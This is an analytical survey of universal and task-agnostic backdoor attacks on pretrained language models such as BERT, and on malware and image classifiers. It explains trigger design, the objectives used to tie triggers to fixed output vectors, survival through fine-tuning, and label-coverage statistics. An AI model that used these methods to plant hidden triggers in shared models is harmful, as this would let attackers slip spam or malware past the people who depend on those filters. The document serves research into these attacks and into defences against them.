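# Universal backdoor attacks on language models and malware detectors, and how they relate to poisoning every class of an image classifier

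## What a backdoor attack controls, and what "universal" means

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. Most backdoor research concerns classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier might label an email as spam or not, a program as malicious or benign, or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. A backdoor gives the attacker some control over which class the model chooses, but the amount of control varies greatly between attacks. Several papers have "universal" in their titles, but the word alone does not show how much control an attack gives, because researchers use it for at least four different properties.

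### A spam filter and a rare word

Suppose a company wants a spam filter. Training a language model from scratch costs too much, so its engineers download BERT, a language model that Google pretrained on a large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own task, using their own emails, each labeled "spam" or "not spam". In the finished filter, the pretrained part computes a vector for each email, called the output representation, and a small classifier turns that vector into one of the two labels.

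Suppose the engineers' copy of BERT came from an attacker, who had adjusted its parameters so that one rare word pushes any email towards "not spam". The company tests its filter, finds it accurate and installs it. The attacker then adds the word to an ordinary spam email, and the filter lets it through.

The rare word is the trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor. In an image, the trigger might be a small patch of pixels, and in a program, a sequence of bytes. "Not spam" is the target class, the label the attacker wants the model to give. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) built this attack and explained why the word should be rare. A common word would activate the backdoor in unrelated emails and expose it, and fine-tuning on text full of that word would probably overwrite its association with the target class.

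Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. An attacker needs both to be high, and the spam experiment by Kurita and colleagues shows that one can be high without the other. On a public collection of emails from the company Enron, a crude method that trained the model directly on triggered examples let through 97.1% of triggered spam. But the filter's score on clean emails (macro F1, which gives both classes equal weight) fell from 99.0 to 41.0, too low for the filter to be usable. A more careful method kept the clean score at 98.8 but let through only 57.8% of the spam, even with 30 trigger words in each email. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam in this collection is too obvious for a few odd words to outweigh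 the rest of the email. Film reviews were far easier to attack. Inserting one word made the model classify every negative review as positive, and clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

ASR figures from different papers do not always measure the same thing. Kurita and colleagues count only inputs from a class other than the target, because a legitimate email classified as "not spam" is no evidence that the trigger worked. Other papers give formulas that count every triggered input, so a trigger with no effect would score about 50% on an evenly split two-class task. Even under the stricter count, a model without a backdoor can score above zero, because its ordinary mistakes count as successes. For example, a BERT with no backdoor classified 4.2% of the triggered negative reviews as positive.

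Clean accuracy matters because it is usually the only thing the victim checks. In *BadNets*, which introduced backdoors in deep learning, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) modelled a user who accepts a model only if it reaches a required accuracy on a private test set. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with a backdoor that made it read one chosen digit as another, and covered all 90 possible pairs. On triggered images, the networks failed to give the attacker's answer at most 0.09% of the time. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a clean test set of any size cannot expose such a backdoor.

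In a backdoor attack, the attacker first picks a change to the input and then alters the model to respond to it. This differs from adversarial examples, the better-known way to fool a classifier, where the attacker searches for an input change that misleads a model trained without tampering.

### Two kinds of access

In a weight-supply attack, the attacker plants the backdoor in a model's weights and gets the victim to use that model. In data poisoning, the attacker alters some of the victim's training examples without directly modifying the model.

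The techniques overlap, which makes the literature confusing. Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors by mixing triggered, mislabelled images into a training set, but theirs is a weight-supply attack because the attacker ran the training and handed over the finished network. *The Ripple Effect* (2025) defines a backdoor attack as one that poisons the target model's training dataset, which leaves open who does the training, though this makes a large practical difference. An attacker who trains the model can choose the objective, run as many steps as needed, check the result before release and even set parameters by hand, whereas a data poisoner can only submit examples.

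Access is also a separate matter from knowledge of the final task. Among weight suppliers the range is wide:

- Gu and colleagues considered, among other cases, a user who outsources the training and sends a description of the network to the attacker. This attacker knows the task and every label in it.
- Kurita and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the task but not the settings of the fine-tuning, and has either the victim's dataset or a stand-in from a similar task. The unknown settings matter. When the victim raised the learning rate (the size of each training step) from 2e-5 to 5e-5, ASR on film reviews fell from 100% to 65%.
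- *BadPre* (2021) criticised earlier attacks on exactly this ground, that a backdoor built for known tasks fails on all others, and aimed at a model that would pass its backdoor to any task.
- Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, likewise assumed an attacker who publishes a language model with no idea what anyone will use it for.

An attacker in this last position cannot choose "not spam" as a target class, because the model is released before the spam filter or its labels exist. The trigger becomes tied to a label only when somebody fine-tunes the model. In the scenario that Shen and colleagues describe, the attacker waits until the filter is online, then sends it triggered messages to see how it classifies them.

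A data poisoner, by contrast, can read the labels in the dataset and so choose a target class before training starts, but cannot see the victim's network or training settings. Some poisoners can change labels as well as inputs. Others must plant the trigger in examples that keep their true labels, which researchers call the clean-label setting. This setting fits malware detection well, because antivirus companies retrain their detectors on samples collected from the wild, some through services where anybody can upload files, and assign the labels themselves. They also tend to train in-house, and Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, point out that they less often start from a public pretrained model. The spam-filter example therefore applies poorly to antivirus software, where poisoned uploads look like the more natural way to attack.

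### Four things that "universal" can mean

When "universal" refers to inputs, it means that one trigger works on almost any input, and such a backdoor is input-universal. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) uses "universal" in this sense. The attacker can add the trigger to any image, whatever its original label, and the classifier outputs a single label fixed in advance. The 90 digit backdoors of Gu and colleagues were not input-universal, because each applied to images of one particular digit.

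When "universal" refers to downstream tasks, it means that the backdoor survives whatever fine-tuning the user does. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) claim this kind of universality in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*. Such a backdoor is usually called task-agnostic.

In a third use, "universal" means that one trigger works across several models. *UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studies diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It presents one faint noise pattern that served as a trigger in three families of diffusion model, under ten different procedures for removing the noise. "Model-agnostic" here means that the same trigger design can be reused across models. The attacker still has to train each model to respond to the pattern, so a backdoor in one model does not give access to another.

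Finally, "universal" can refer to target classes. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) use it to mean that the attacker can make the classifier assign any image to any class in its label set, and can choose the class when using the backdoor. Such a backdoor is class-universal. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the word the same way in *IU*, for an image-classifier attack whose triggers are too faint to see.

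A single paper can use "universal" in several of these senses. *UOR* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports separate universality scores over tasks, pretrained models and ways of adapting a model to its task. Each score averages a quantity that is itself a mean over a task's labels, so it also reflects reach across classes but doesn't isolate it.

None of the four properties implies the others, and malware detection is the clearest example. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier attack, by Severi and others, in which any malicious program carrying the trigger passes as "benign". That backdoor is input-universal but has only one target class. Transfer between models does not add target classes. *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* presents a trigger that cuts a detector's accuracy on marked malware to nearly 0% and transfers between datasets and types of model, but it still only gets malware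 labelled "benign". *Universal backdoor attack on deep neural networks for malware detection* (2023) presents an attack that works on three different networks and also pushes files towards one chosen label. Han and colleagues' trigger works across images and models, but it makes the diffusion model draw one fixed picture.

A backdoor can also produce every label without letting the attacker choose which one a given input receives. In another digit experiment, Gu and colleagues planted a single trigger designed to raise every digit by one, so that a 3 was classified as a 4 and a 4 as a 5. It worked on more than 99% of triggered images. All ten labels appear among the outputs, but the attacker would need a different backdoor to turn a 3 into a 7.

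### Why the number of classes matters

With two classes, there is almost no difference between controlling one target class and controlling every target class. A detector that sorts programs into malicious and benign has only one wrong answer for each program, so causing any mistake is the same as causing the intended one. Only one of the two possible errors, classifying malware as benign, is much use to a malware author. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, allows 999 wrong answers for each image. A task with K classes has K × (K − 1) ordered pairs of true class and target class. A spam filter has 2 pairs, handwritten digits have 90, few enough that Gu and colleagues could build a separate backdoor for each, and ImageNet-1K has 999,000.

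The specific wrong answer a model gives can matter more than the fact that it is wrong. Gu and colleagues also attacked a detector of American traffic signs with three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The backdoored detector classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker on them as speed limits, which could send a self-driving car through a junction. Misclassifying a stop sign as a warning sign would presumably be less useful to an attacker who wants the car to keep going.

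For attackers who cannot choose labels in advance, the natural measure is label coverage: the share of a task's labels that at least one of the attacker's triggers can produce. Du and colleagues make this exact in three steps. They insert each trigger into a set of held-out texts and take the label that the fine-tuned model returns most often as that trigger's target. For each label they keep the best ASR among the triggers that point to it. A label counts as covered if this figure reaches a threshold, which they set at 0.9:

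label coverage = (labels whose best trigger has an ASR of at least 0.9) ÷ (all labels in the task)

Suppose an attacker has six reliable triggers for a task with five labels. If three triggers lead to the first label, two to the second and one to the third, coverage is 3/5, and the attacker can't send any input to the remaining two labels. The average ASR per trigger would still be high, so a high ASR alone is little evidence of how many labels the attacker can reach. Under the same definition, the trigger that raises every digit by one covers no label, because its most frequent output accounts for only about a tenth of the triggered images, far below 0.9.

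### What to ask of each study

Three questions distinguish the attacks better than the word "universal" does. One is what access the attack assumes, which covers whether the attacker supplies the model's weights or only some of the training data, and how much the attacker knows about the final task.

Attacks also differ in when the target class is fixed. This can happen before training, as with the spam filter, or during the victim's fine-tuning, when the attacker cannot choose the class. The attacker can choose freely among classes only if the target is not fixed until the attacker presents the input.

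To control each further class, a data poisoner has to alter more training examples. Gu and colleagues found in their digit experiments that a larger share of triggered images strengthened the backdoor but also raised the error on clean ones. A weight supplier who does not know the task has to add more triggers, but a new trigger may land on a label that an earlier one already covers and so add no further class.

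## Analytical arguments: how a trigger tied to no label can reach many labels

A task-agnostic attacker has no labels to target but controls the model's output representation, which is a vector of 768 numbers in the standard BERT model. The attacker ties each trigger to a fixed vector, and the user's own classifier later turns that vector into a label. It is hard to choose vectors that the classifier will map to different labels, because the classifier does not exist yet.

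### Replacing the label with a vector

The attacker takes an ordinary pretrained model and trains it further with two aims. Text that contains a trigger should produce a vector the attacker has picked, whatever else the text contains. Text without a trigger should produce the vector it produced before, or at least an equally useful one. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, a study of defences, write the objective for this whole family of attacks as a sum to minimise over the model's parameters θ:

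Σₓ Σᵢ L_E( M(x ⊕ tᵢ; θ), vᵢ ) + Σₓ L_U( M(x; θ) )

M(x; θ) is the model's output for text x, and x ⊕ tᵢ is the same text with the i-th trigger inserted. L_E measures how far the triggered output lies from its chosen vector vᵢ, and L_U measures how much the training has damaged the model on clean text.

Published attacks differ mainly in the second term. Zhang and colleagues call theirs NeuBA, for "neuron-level backdoor attack", and minimise L_BD + L_PT. L_BD pulls triggered outputs towards their vectors, and L_PT is the model's original pretraining task, which for BERT is mostly filling in hidden words. Shen and colleagues instead keep a frozen copy of the original model as a reference. BERT splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts a special marker at the front, whose output vector classifiers normally read. The losses are:

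clean text: Σᵢ MSE(Tᵢ, Tᵢ′)

triggered text: Σᵢ MSE(Tᵢ, Tᵢ′) over all tokens except the front marker, plus MSE(T₀, V)

MSE is the mean squared error, Tᵢ and Tᵢ′ are the outputs for token i in the new model and the reference, T₀ is the output for the front marker, and V is the chosen vector. Without the clean-text loss, the marker's vector would move to V on clean text as well. Du and colleagues also compare against a clean copy, because this comparison works whatever tasks a model was pretrained on. Neither approach requires pretraining from scratch, and Du and colleagues used a sample of 30,000 texts.

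The same construction also applies to audio. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, train speech models to output a fixed vector, such as all ones, whenever a background sound like a siren is present. They reason that a fixed vector carries no information about the input, so any task that depends on the vector must perform worse. One vector is enough to make the system fail, but an attacker who wants to choose among wrong answers needs several vectors that map to different labels.

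Even a task-agnostic attacker has to guess which output the user will read. Some audio applications use a weighted sum of all the model's layers, so a backdoor that controls only the last layer would leave useful information in the earlier ones. Yun and colleagues therefore target an intermediate layer, whose output feeds all the later ones. Some language classifiers average the vectors of all tokens instead of using the front marker's vector, so Shen and colleagues had to train a separate variant for them.

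Measurements on BERT show that a backdoor trigger can largely determine the vector the model produces for a text. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In an untampered BERT, Zhao and colleagues found a similarity of 0.97 between the vectors for clean and triggered texts, so the trigger word barely changed the vector. In a backdoored BERT, this similarity fell to 0.08, while triggered texts had a similarity of 0.99 to one another. A classifier that receives nearly the same vector for every triggered text will give nearly all of them the same label, which makes each trigger input-universal.

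Shen and colleagues traced the backdoor to the transformer layers by swapping parts between a clean and a backdoored BERT. The backdoored transformer layers still produced the chosen vector when combined with the clean model's embedding layer, the table that gives each token its initial vector. Clean transformer layers combined with the backdoored embedding layer did not. Inspecting the trigger's entry in the embedding table would therefore reveal little. In an example sentence, the attention from the front marker to one piece of the trigger was unusually high from the seventh of the twelve layers onwards.

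### Why fine-tuning may leave the backdoor in place

Fine-tuning usually changes every parameter in the model, so it could easily destroy the link between trigger and vector. Zhang and colleagues expect the link to survive because fine-tuning uses only the user's texts. If none of them contains the trigger, no training example directly penalises the model's output on triggered text. Training can still change that output indirectly, because the same parameters process all text, but fine-tuning tends to change a pretrained model only slightly. Triggered text should therefore still produce an output close to v.

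This suggests that the backdoor will survive fine-tuning but doesn't guarantee it. *LMSanitator* (2023), a paper on defending against these attacks, claims only that the output stays near the chosen vector if training on the downstream task does not remove the backdoor. Enough data can remove it. In one experiment by Shen and colleagues, fine-tuning on 512,000 examples neutralised the attack, though they note that most public classification datasets have fewer than 100,000.

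It is less clear which triggers survive fine-tuning best. Zhang and colleagues recommend rare ones, and found that triggers weakened more when they appeared in the fine-tuning data or resembled words that did. Shen and colleagues found that some very common words survived well, while words relevant to the task, such as "great" in product reviews, weakened. They suggest that fine-tuning has little effect on how the model handles words the task does not depend on. If so, rarity is a rough guide to how much fine-tuning will change the way the model handles a word.

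Zhao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning shifts a model's outputs so much that a defender who recorded suspicious vectors beforehand may fail to recognise them afterwards. The backdoor can still work when the vector moves from where the attacker put it, as long as triggered texts move together and end up inside the region that the classifier assigns to a single label.

The attacker loses control over which label that is. The user's classifier starts from random weights and learns from clean texts, which lie far from v, so its label at v is an extrapolation that no training example corrects. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same backdoored model with different random seeds and found that the label produced by a given trigger changed from run to run. The attacker can only plant several vectors, placed so that most classifiers will assign them different labels.

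### Four ways to place the vectors

For NeuBA, Zhang and colleagues used six triggers and set their vectors far from each other. Du and colleagues, who reimplemented the attack as a baseline, describe the vectors as "alternating orthogonalized" (orthogonal means perpendicular). Perpendicular vectors are well separated, but a large label region can easily contain two of them.

Shen and colleagues proposed two explicit rules, POR-1 and POR-2, named after the "predefined output representation" each trigger produces. Both rules cut the vector into equal blocks and fill each block entirely with +1 or entirely with −1. POR-1 uses n blocks and n + 1 triggers. For trigger j, block i has the value

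aᵢ = +1 if i < j, and aᵢ = −1 if i ≥ j

The first trigger's vector is all −1, and each later vector flips one more block to +1 until the last is all +1. Shen and colleagues used n = 8, which gives nine triggers and blocks of 96 numbers. They conjectured that this gradual transition would keep the vectors from all falling on the boundary between labels. But neighbouring vectors agree in seven of the eight blocks, so their cosine similarity is 0.75, and a classifier will often give them the same label. Only the first and last vectors are exactly opposite.

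POR-2 uses m blocks and every possible combination of signs:

V = (a₁, …, aₘ), with each aᵢ equal to −1 or +1, giving 2ᵐ vectors

With m = 3 there are eight vectors, each made of three blocks of 256 numbers, and they form the corners of a cube. The nearest corners agree in two of the three blocks, which gives a cosine similarity of 1/3, and every corner has an exact opposite in the set. Three signs are enough to identify a corner, but each corner still has its own trigger, so the attacker must plant eight triggers, or sixteen with m = 4.

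The case for POR-2 rests on the assumption that label regions are spread evenly through the space of possible outputs, so that evenly spread vectors hit many of them. Shen and colleagues treat POR-2's higher label coverage as confirmation of this assumption. That seems too strong, because POR-2's vectors are farther apart than POR-1's, and vectors that are farther apart should land in different regions more often under many arrangements, including uneven ones.

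Du and colleagues object that hand-picked vectors may suit one pretrained model and not another. Their attack, UOR (for "uniform and universal output representations"), does not fix the vectors in advance. It sorts the training texts into n + 1 groups, one for each trigger and one for clean text, and learns positions for the groups with a supervised contrastive loss:

L_p = − average of log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) ÷ Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ]

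Here zᵢ is the output vector of text i, and zₚ is that of another text from the same group. The sum in the denominator runs over all texts except i. The average is over every text i and the other texts p in its group. The constant τ, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity.

A small example shows how training spreads the groups out. Suppose a text and another from its group have the same vector, of length 1, and there are two texts from other groups. If all four vectors coincide, the loss for the first text is log 3, about 1.10. If the vectors from other groups are perpendicular to it, the loss falls to 0.24, and if their cosine similarity to it is −0.5, the loss falls to 0.09. So training gathers the texts of each group and keeps pushing different groups apart even after they are perpendicular.

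A second term, L_c, is the squared difference between the backdoored and clean models' outputs on clean text, and the full objective is L_p + λL_c, with λ = 1. The two terms partly conflict, because L_p gathers clean texts into one cluster while L_c keeps each at its original position. A variant called UOR-G also searches the vocabulary for trigger words that lower the contrastive loss. The search comes before the backdoor training, because replacing a trigger afterwards would waste the training already done on it.

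Eight vectors can be spread more evenly than the corners of POR-2's cube. In 768 dimensions, every pair can have a cosine similarity of −1/7, so no two are as close as the cube's neighbouring corners. A learned arrangement can move towards this kind of spacing, but it loses POR-2's exact opposites. Any spacing also describes the model only as the attacker releases it, before further tuning. Du and colleagues acknowledge that different ways of tuning reshape the output space differently, and that even an optimally even spread would struggle to cover every resulting arrangement.

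### When opposite vectors give different labels

Shen and colleagues support the use of opposite vectors with an argument about linear classifiers. Such a classifier computes one score for each label,

G(V) = WV + B

and returns the label with the highest score. W is a matrix of learned weights, and B is the bias, a constant head start for each label. Suppose a task has two labels and a trigger with vector V produces one of them. The attacker would like a second vector V′ that reverses the scores, so that G(V′) = −G(V). This requires WV′ = −WV − 2B, but W and B do not exist when the attacker releases the model. Choosing V′ = −V gives −WV + B, which misses the target by 2B. Without knowledge of the bias, that is a reasonable best guess.

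With two labels, only the difference between the scores matters. Call this difference the margin and write it as w·V + b, where w and b are the differences in weights and in bias. A positive margin gives label 1 and a negative margin gives label 0. Suppose the vector contributes w·V = 2:

- With a bias of 0.5, the margins are 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for V and −2 + 0.5 = −1.5 for −V. The label flips, and the two triggers cover both labels.
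- With a bias of 3, the margins are 5 and 1. Both triggers produce label 1, and the attacker has no way to reach label 0.

The label flips exactly when the vector's contribution is larger in size than the bias. A large bias could come from unbalanced training data, for instance if nearly all the emails used to train a spam filter are legitimate.

Fine-tuning can create the same problem even if the classifier has no bias. Suppose it shifts all triggered outputs by the same amount s, so that V becomes V + s and −V becomes −V + s. The margins are then w·V + (w·s + b) and −w·V + (w·s + b). The shift acts as extra bias, and a large enough shift makes both triggers produce the same label.

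Zhang and colleagues attacked image networks that use batch normalisation, a layer that rescales internal values using statistics of the data. In two of three tasks, every trigger led to the same class. A shared displacement of all triggered outputs would produce this pattern and may have caused it. They found unusually large normalisation parameters in the backdoored networks and guessed that the backdoor sat in those parameters and became skewed when the user's data differed from the pretraining data, but they did not test this.

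The argument extends to more labels, but it yields less. If all labels have equal bias, V and −V can never share a label (ties aside), because the label with the highest score for V has the lowest score for −V. With unequal biases they share label c only if, for every other label k,

b_c − b_k > |(w_c − w_k)·V|

so c's head start must outweigh the vector's effect in every comparison. That is a demanding condition, and opposite vectors will usually separate. But an opposite pair guarantees only two labels, and several pairs may guarantee no more than that. Suppose two labels have large weights in opposite directions and the other labels have weights near zero. All eight corners of POR-2 can then land on those two labels, four on each, even in a task with ten labels. The proof also needs a linear classifier, whereas Shen and colleagues describe the user's classifier as a small neural network,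 which may have further layers.

### How many labels a set of triggers can reach

Each trigger leads to one vector and each vector to one label, so n triggers can reach at most n labels, and coverage in a task with C labels cannot exceed n/C. Fifteen triggers could in principle cover every class in a 14-class task, but at most 1.5% of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that NeuBA does not easily apply to tasks with more classes than triggers.

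Actual coverage will usually be lower, because triggers collide. An idealised calculation, which comes from none of the attack papers, gives a sense of how much lower. Assume that every trigger works and that each lands on one of the C labels at random, with equal probability and independently of the others. One trigger misses a particular label with probability 1 − 1/C, and all n miss it with probability (1 − 1/C)ⁿ. Averaging over the labels gives

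expected coverage = 1 − (1 − 1/C)ⁿ

When k of the C labels are still missing, reaching a new one takes C/k triggers on average, so reaching every label takes an average of C × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/C) triggers.

| Labels in the task | Triggers | Most labels reachable | Expected coverage | Average triggers needed for every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 8.3 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 61% | 25.5 |
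| 9 | 16 | 9 | 85% | 25.5 |
| 14 | 15 | 14 | 67% | 45.5 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 15 | 1.5% | 7,485 |

Even when expected coverage is high, some labels are often missed. With eight triggers and four labels, expected coverage is 90%, but all four labels are covered only 62% of the time. The last few labels also require the most additional triggers. For 1,000 classes, about 2,300 triggers give an expected coverage of 90%, and covering the remaining tenth more than triples the number of triggers needed.

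The triggers are not independent, as the formula assumes, because attackers choose vectors to avoid collisions. With two labels and no bias, a pair of opposite vectors always covers both labels, while the formula gives an expected coverage of 75%. Dependence can also hurt the attacker. POR-1's neighbouring vectors are so similar that they should collide more often than random ones, and a large bias or a common shift makes all triggers collide at once.

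Assuming that a trigger is equally likely to land on each label is also generous. If triggers land independently, any inequality between the labels' probabilities lowers expected coverage, because more triggers land on labels that are already covered. For example, when one of four labels receives 70% of triggers and the others 10% each, eight triggers cover 68% of the labels on average, compared with 90% when the probabilities are equal.

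There is some evidence that labels do differ in this way. *The Ripple Effect* examined BERT models with backdoors tied to film-review sentiment and trained new classifiers on top of them for unrelated tasks, leaving the backdoored models unchanged. In a task with 14 classes, one backdoor sent 99.88% of triggered texts to "animal", a class that received about 6% of clean texts. In a gender-classification task, a backdoor aimed at "positive" and another aimed at "negative" both sent most triggered texts to "female". The comparison is loose, because these were separate models with separately trained classifiers and nobody had chosen their vectors to be opposite. Still, a label with an unusually large region would produce this result.

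The calculation also assumes that every trigger survives fine-tuning. If each survives independently with probability r, expected coverage becomes 1 − (1 − r/C)ⁿ. For eight triggers and nine labels, a survival rate of 70% reduces expected coverage from 61% to 48%. Because these errors bias the result in different directions, the formula is a baseline rather than a prediction. It still comes fairly close to what Shen and colleagues measured for POR-2 on a nine-class task, which was 68% with eight triggers and 82% with sixteen.

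Better placement reduces collisions, but n triggers used one at a time can still reach at most n labels. Reaching more would require combining triggers, which Zhang and colleagues suggest as future work. Some image attacks do this by making the trigger a binary code. Thirteen trigger words have 8,191 non-empty combinations, more than the 7,485 random placements needed on average to reach 1,000 classes. But each combination would have to produce its own distinct vector, and the attacks described here train on one trigger at a time, so their objectives don't train pairs of triggers to produce new vectors.

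## Experiments on pretrained language models

Tests of NeuBA, POR and UOR follow the same procedure. The researchers plant several triggers in a pretrained model, fine-tune it on an ordinary task as a victim would, and check which label each trigger produces. Most of the tests use BERT, which has 110 million parameters. All three papers report triggers that survive fine-tuning. For tasks with more than two labels, only the POR and UOR papers measure how many labels the triggers reach. Both report much weaker results for NeuBA than its own paper does.

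### NeuBA on two-class tasks

Zhang and colleagues planted six triggers in BERT and another six in RoBERTa, a later model that also has 12 layers. They then fine-tuned each model on film-review sentiment (SST-2), toxic posts (OLID) and spam (Enron). The table gives the ASR towards each label, in percent.

| Model | Positive | Negative | Toxic | Not toxic | Spam | Not spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
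| BERT | 100.0 | 93.0 | 99.9 | 91.9 | 99.2 | 92.5 |
| RoBERTa | 96.7 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Clean scores stayed within 0.4 points of untampered models' scores. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data directly, as in BadNets. On BERT, this attack had a 100% success rate for every label, but the clean score on toxic posts fell from 80.7 to 77.9. So an attacker who knew nothing about the task did almost as well as one who controlled the fine-tuning data.

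Each figure in the table is the ASR of the best trigger for that label, so the table doesn't show how much weaker the other five triggers may be. Zhang and colleagues write that they take the best ASR on each label "in different seeds" (a seed fixes the random choices in a training run). They probably took the best trigger for each label within each of five runs and averaged the results, since they give a standard deviation for each figure, which a single best run would not have. For negative reviews, the mean of 93.0 and standard deviation of 13.7 fit four runs close to 100% and one at about 66%. The figures for "not toxic" and "not spam" fit the same pattern, with the low run at about 60% and 64% respectively. An unlucky seed could therefore reduce the ASR on a label by a third or more.

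Although the label each trigger produced changed with the random seed, most triggers had an attack success rate near 100% towards that label. If six triggers were each assigned one of two labels at random, all six would get the same label in only one run out of 32. Six working triggers would therefore usually give high scores on both labels even without careful placement. The experiment is good evidence that triggers can survive fine-tuning, but weak evidence that Zhang and colleagues placed their vectors well.

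Zhang and colleagues tested only two-class tasks, including a traffic-sign dataset that they reduced to two signs. They expect the same performance in tasks with more classes, because the link between a trigger and its label doesn't depend on how many labels there are. That is reasonable for a single trigger, but it doesn't imply that six triggers will spread over ten labels.

### Counting insertions and labels in POR

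Shen and colleagues argue that ASR suits images better than text. An image usually contains one copy of the trigger, whereas an attacker can insert a word into a text many times. One copy may have no effect on a long email, while ten would overwhelm a short tweet. They therefore count how many copies it takes to change a text's label to the trigger's own label, and report the share of the text's characters that these copies occupy. For instance, two copies of a five-letter trigger occupy 5% of a 200-character review.

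With nine rare words as triggers, the attack needed an average of 2.40 copies of a trigger on a BERT model fine-tuned on Amazon product reviews and 1.88 on one fine-tuned on tweets. Short meaningless strings did about as well on the reviews, at 2.15 copies, and took up only 2.3% of the characters, compared with 7.5% for the rare words. Spam was harder to attack, as Kurita and colleagues had also found. In a separate test with one trigger per model, film reviews needed between 1.0 and 1.5 copies, but the Enron emails needed 5.0 and another spam collection 6.2. Shen and colleagues also used film reviews to plant a backdoor with the earlier method of Kurita and colleagues. When they moved it to the Enron task, it needed 9.3 copies.

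The count measures how strongly a trigger acts but not which label it produces. To measure label coverage, Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in their models and fine-tuned them ten times, using the two placement rules from the previous section. POR-1 changes the vector gradually from all −1 to all +1, and POR-2 uses the corners of a cube. The last column below gives the coverage expected if every trigger works and produces a random label.

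| Task | Labels | Placement | Triggers | Measured coverage | Random landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 4 | POR-1 | 9 | 75% | 92% |
| AGNews | 4 | POR-2 | 8 | 95% | 90% |
| Subjects | 4 | POR-1 | 9 | 77.5% | 92% |
| Subjects | 4 | POR-2 | 8 | 90% | 90% |
| YouTube | 9 | POR-1 | 9 | 45.6% | 65% |
| YouTube | 9 | POR-2 | 8 | 67.8% | 61% |
| YouTube | 9 | POR-1 | 17 | 58% | 86% |
| YouTube | 9 | POR-2 | 16 | 82% | 85% |

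POR-1 always covered fewer labels than the same number of randomly landing triggers would. On the YouTube task, its nine triggers covered about as many labels as five randomly landing ones would, and its seventeen about as many as seven. This is consistent with the geometry, since dividing the vector into more blocks raises the cosine similarity of neighbouring vectors, from 0.75 with nine triggers to 0.875 with seventeen.

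POR-2 clearly beats POR-1, but it is hard to say whether it does better than triggers landing on labels at random. Over ten runs on AGNews, a set of news articles in four topics, it reached only two more labels out of 40 than random landing would. On YouTube, the advantage is about six labels out of 90 with eight triggers and disappears with sixteen. Even so, POR-2 gave the attacker every AGNews label in at least eight of the ten runs, which is close to a free choice of target once the attacker has found out which trigger produces which label.

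The reported coverage is probably higher than an attacker would achieve, for two reasons. Shen and colleagues counted the labels that triggers "can map to" without stating a minimum attack success rate, so a label may count even if its trigger fails on many texts. They also fine-tuned on only 8,000 texts by default, while many users would have more data and so would change the model more.

### Strong triggers and many labels in UOR

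Du and colleagues introduced separate measures for the strength of the triggers and for their reach. Let ASRᵢ be the success rate of trigger i towards the label it most often produces. For n triggers and C labels,

T-ASR = (ASR₁ + … + ASRₙ) ÷ n

L-ASR = (best₁ + … + best_C) ÷ C

where best_c is the highest ASR among the triggers that produce label c, or zero if no trigger produces it. T-ASR is therefore an average over triggers and L-ASR an average over labels. Their third measure, average label coverage (ALC), is the label coverage defined earlier, with its threshold of 90%.

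The measures can differ greatly. Du and colleagues planted three POR-2 triggers in BERT and fine-tuned it to detect toxic tweets. T-ASR was 100%, but L-ASR was only 50% because all three triggers produced the same label.

A high T-ASR does not prove that a model has a backdoor. On HateSpeech, a collection of forum posts, a BERT with no backdoor had a T-ASR of 76.35%. This figure appears to exclude posts already in the target class, since clean models score below 10% on balanced tasks. Most posts in the collection are harmless, and a model that has seen few hateful examples often labels hateful posts harmless. Du and colleagues' method then makes "harmless" the target of every trigger, so ordinary mistakes count as successful attacks. The model made about 179 errors on the 2,000 test posts. If the trigger words changed nothing, these errors include 76.35% of the hateful posts, which can therefore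 make up at most about 12% of the test set.

L-ASR limits this inflation but doesn't remove it. The clean model's L-ASR on HateSpeech was 39.29%, and a model that labelled every post harmless would have a T-ASR of 100% and an L-ASR of 50%. POR-1 and POR-2 both scored exactly this. UOR had an L-ASR of 99.92% on the same task, which is possible only if its triggers reliably produce both labels.

These two-class experiments also test the argument for opposite vectors. With three triggers, the POR-1 rule gives one vector that is all −1, one that is half −1 and half +1, and one that is all +1, so the set contains an exact opposite pair. Yet L-ASR was 50.00% on SST-2, toxic tweets and HateSpeech, so no trigger produced the second label. A large bias could explain this on HateSpeech, where the labels are very uneven. SST-2 is roughly balanced, so it seems more likely there that fine-tuning shifted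 all the triggered outputs in the same direction, or that one trigger never produced its intended vector.

On tasks with more labels, UOR covered more of the labels than POR did. The table gives ALC for BERT. UOR-G is the version of UOR that also searches for suitable trigger words.

| Task | Labels | Triggers | Random landing | POR-1 | POR-2 | UOR | UOR-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 4 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
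| SST-5 | 5 | 6 | 0.74 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
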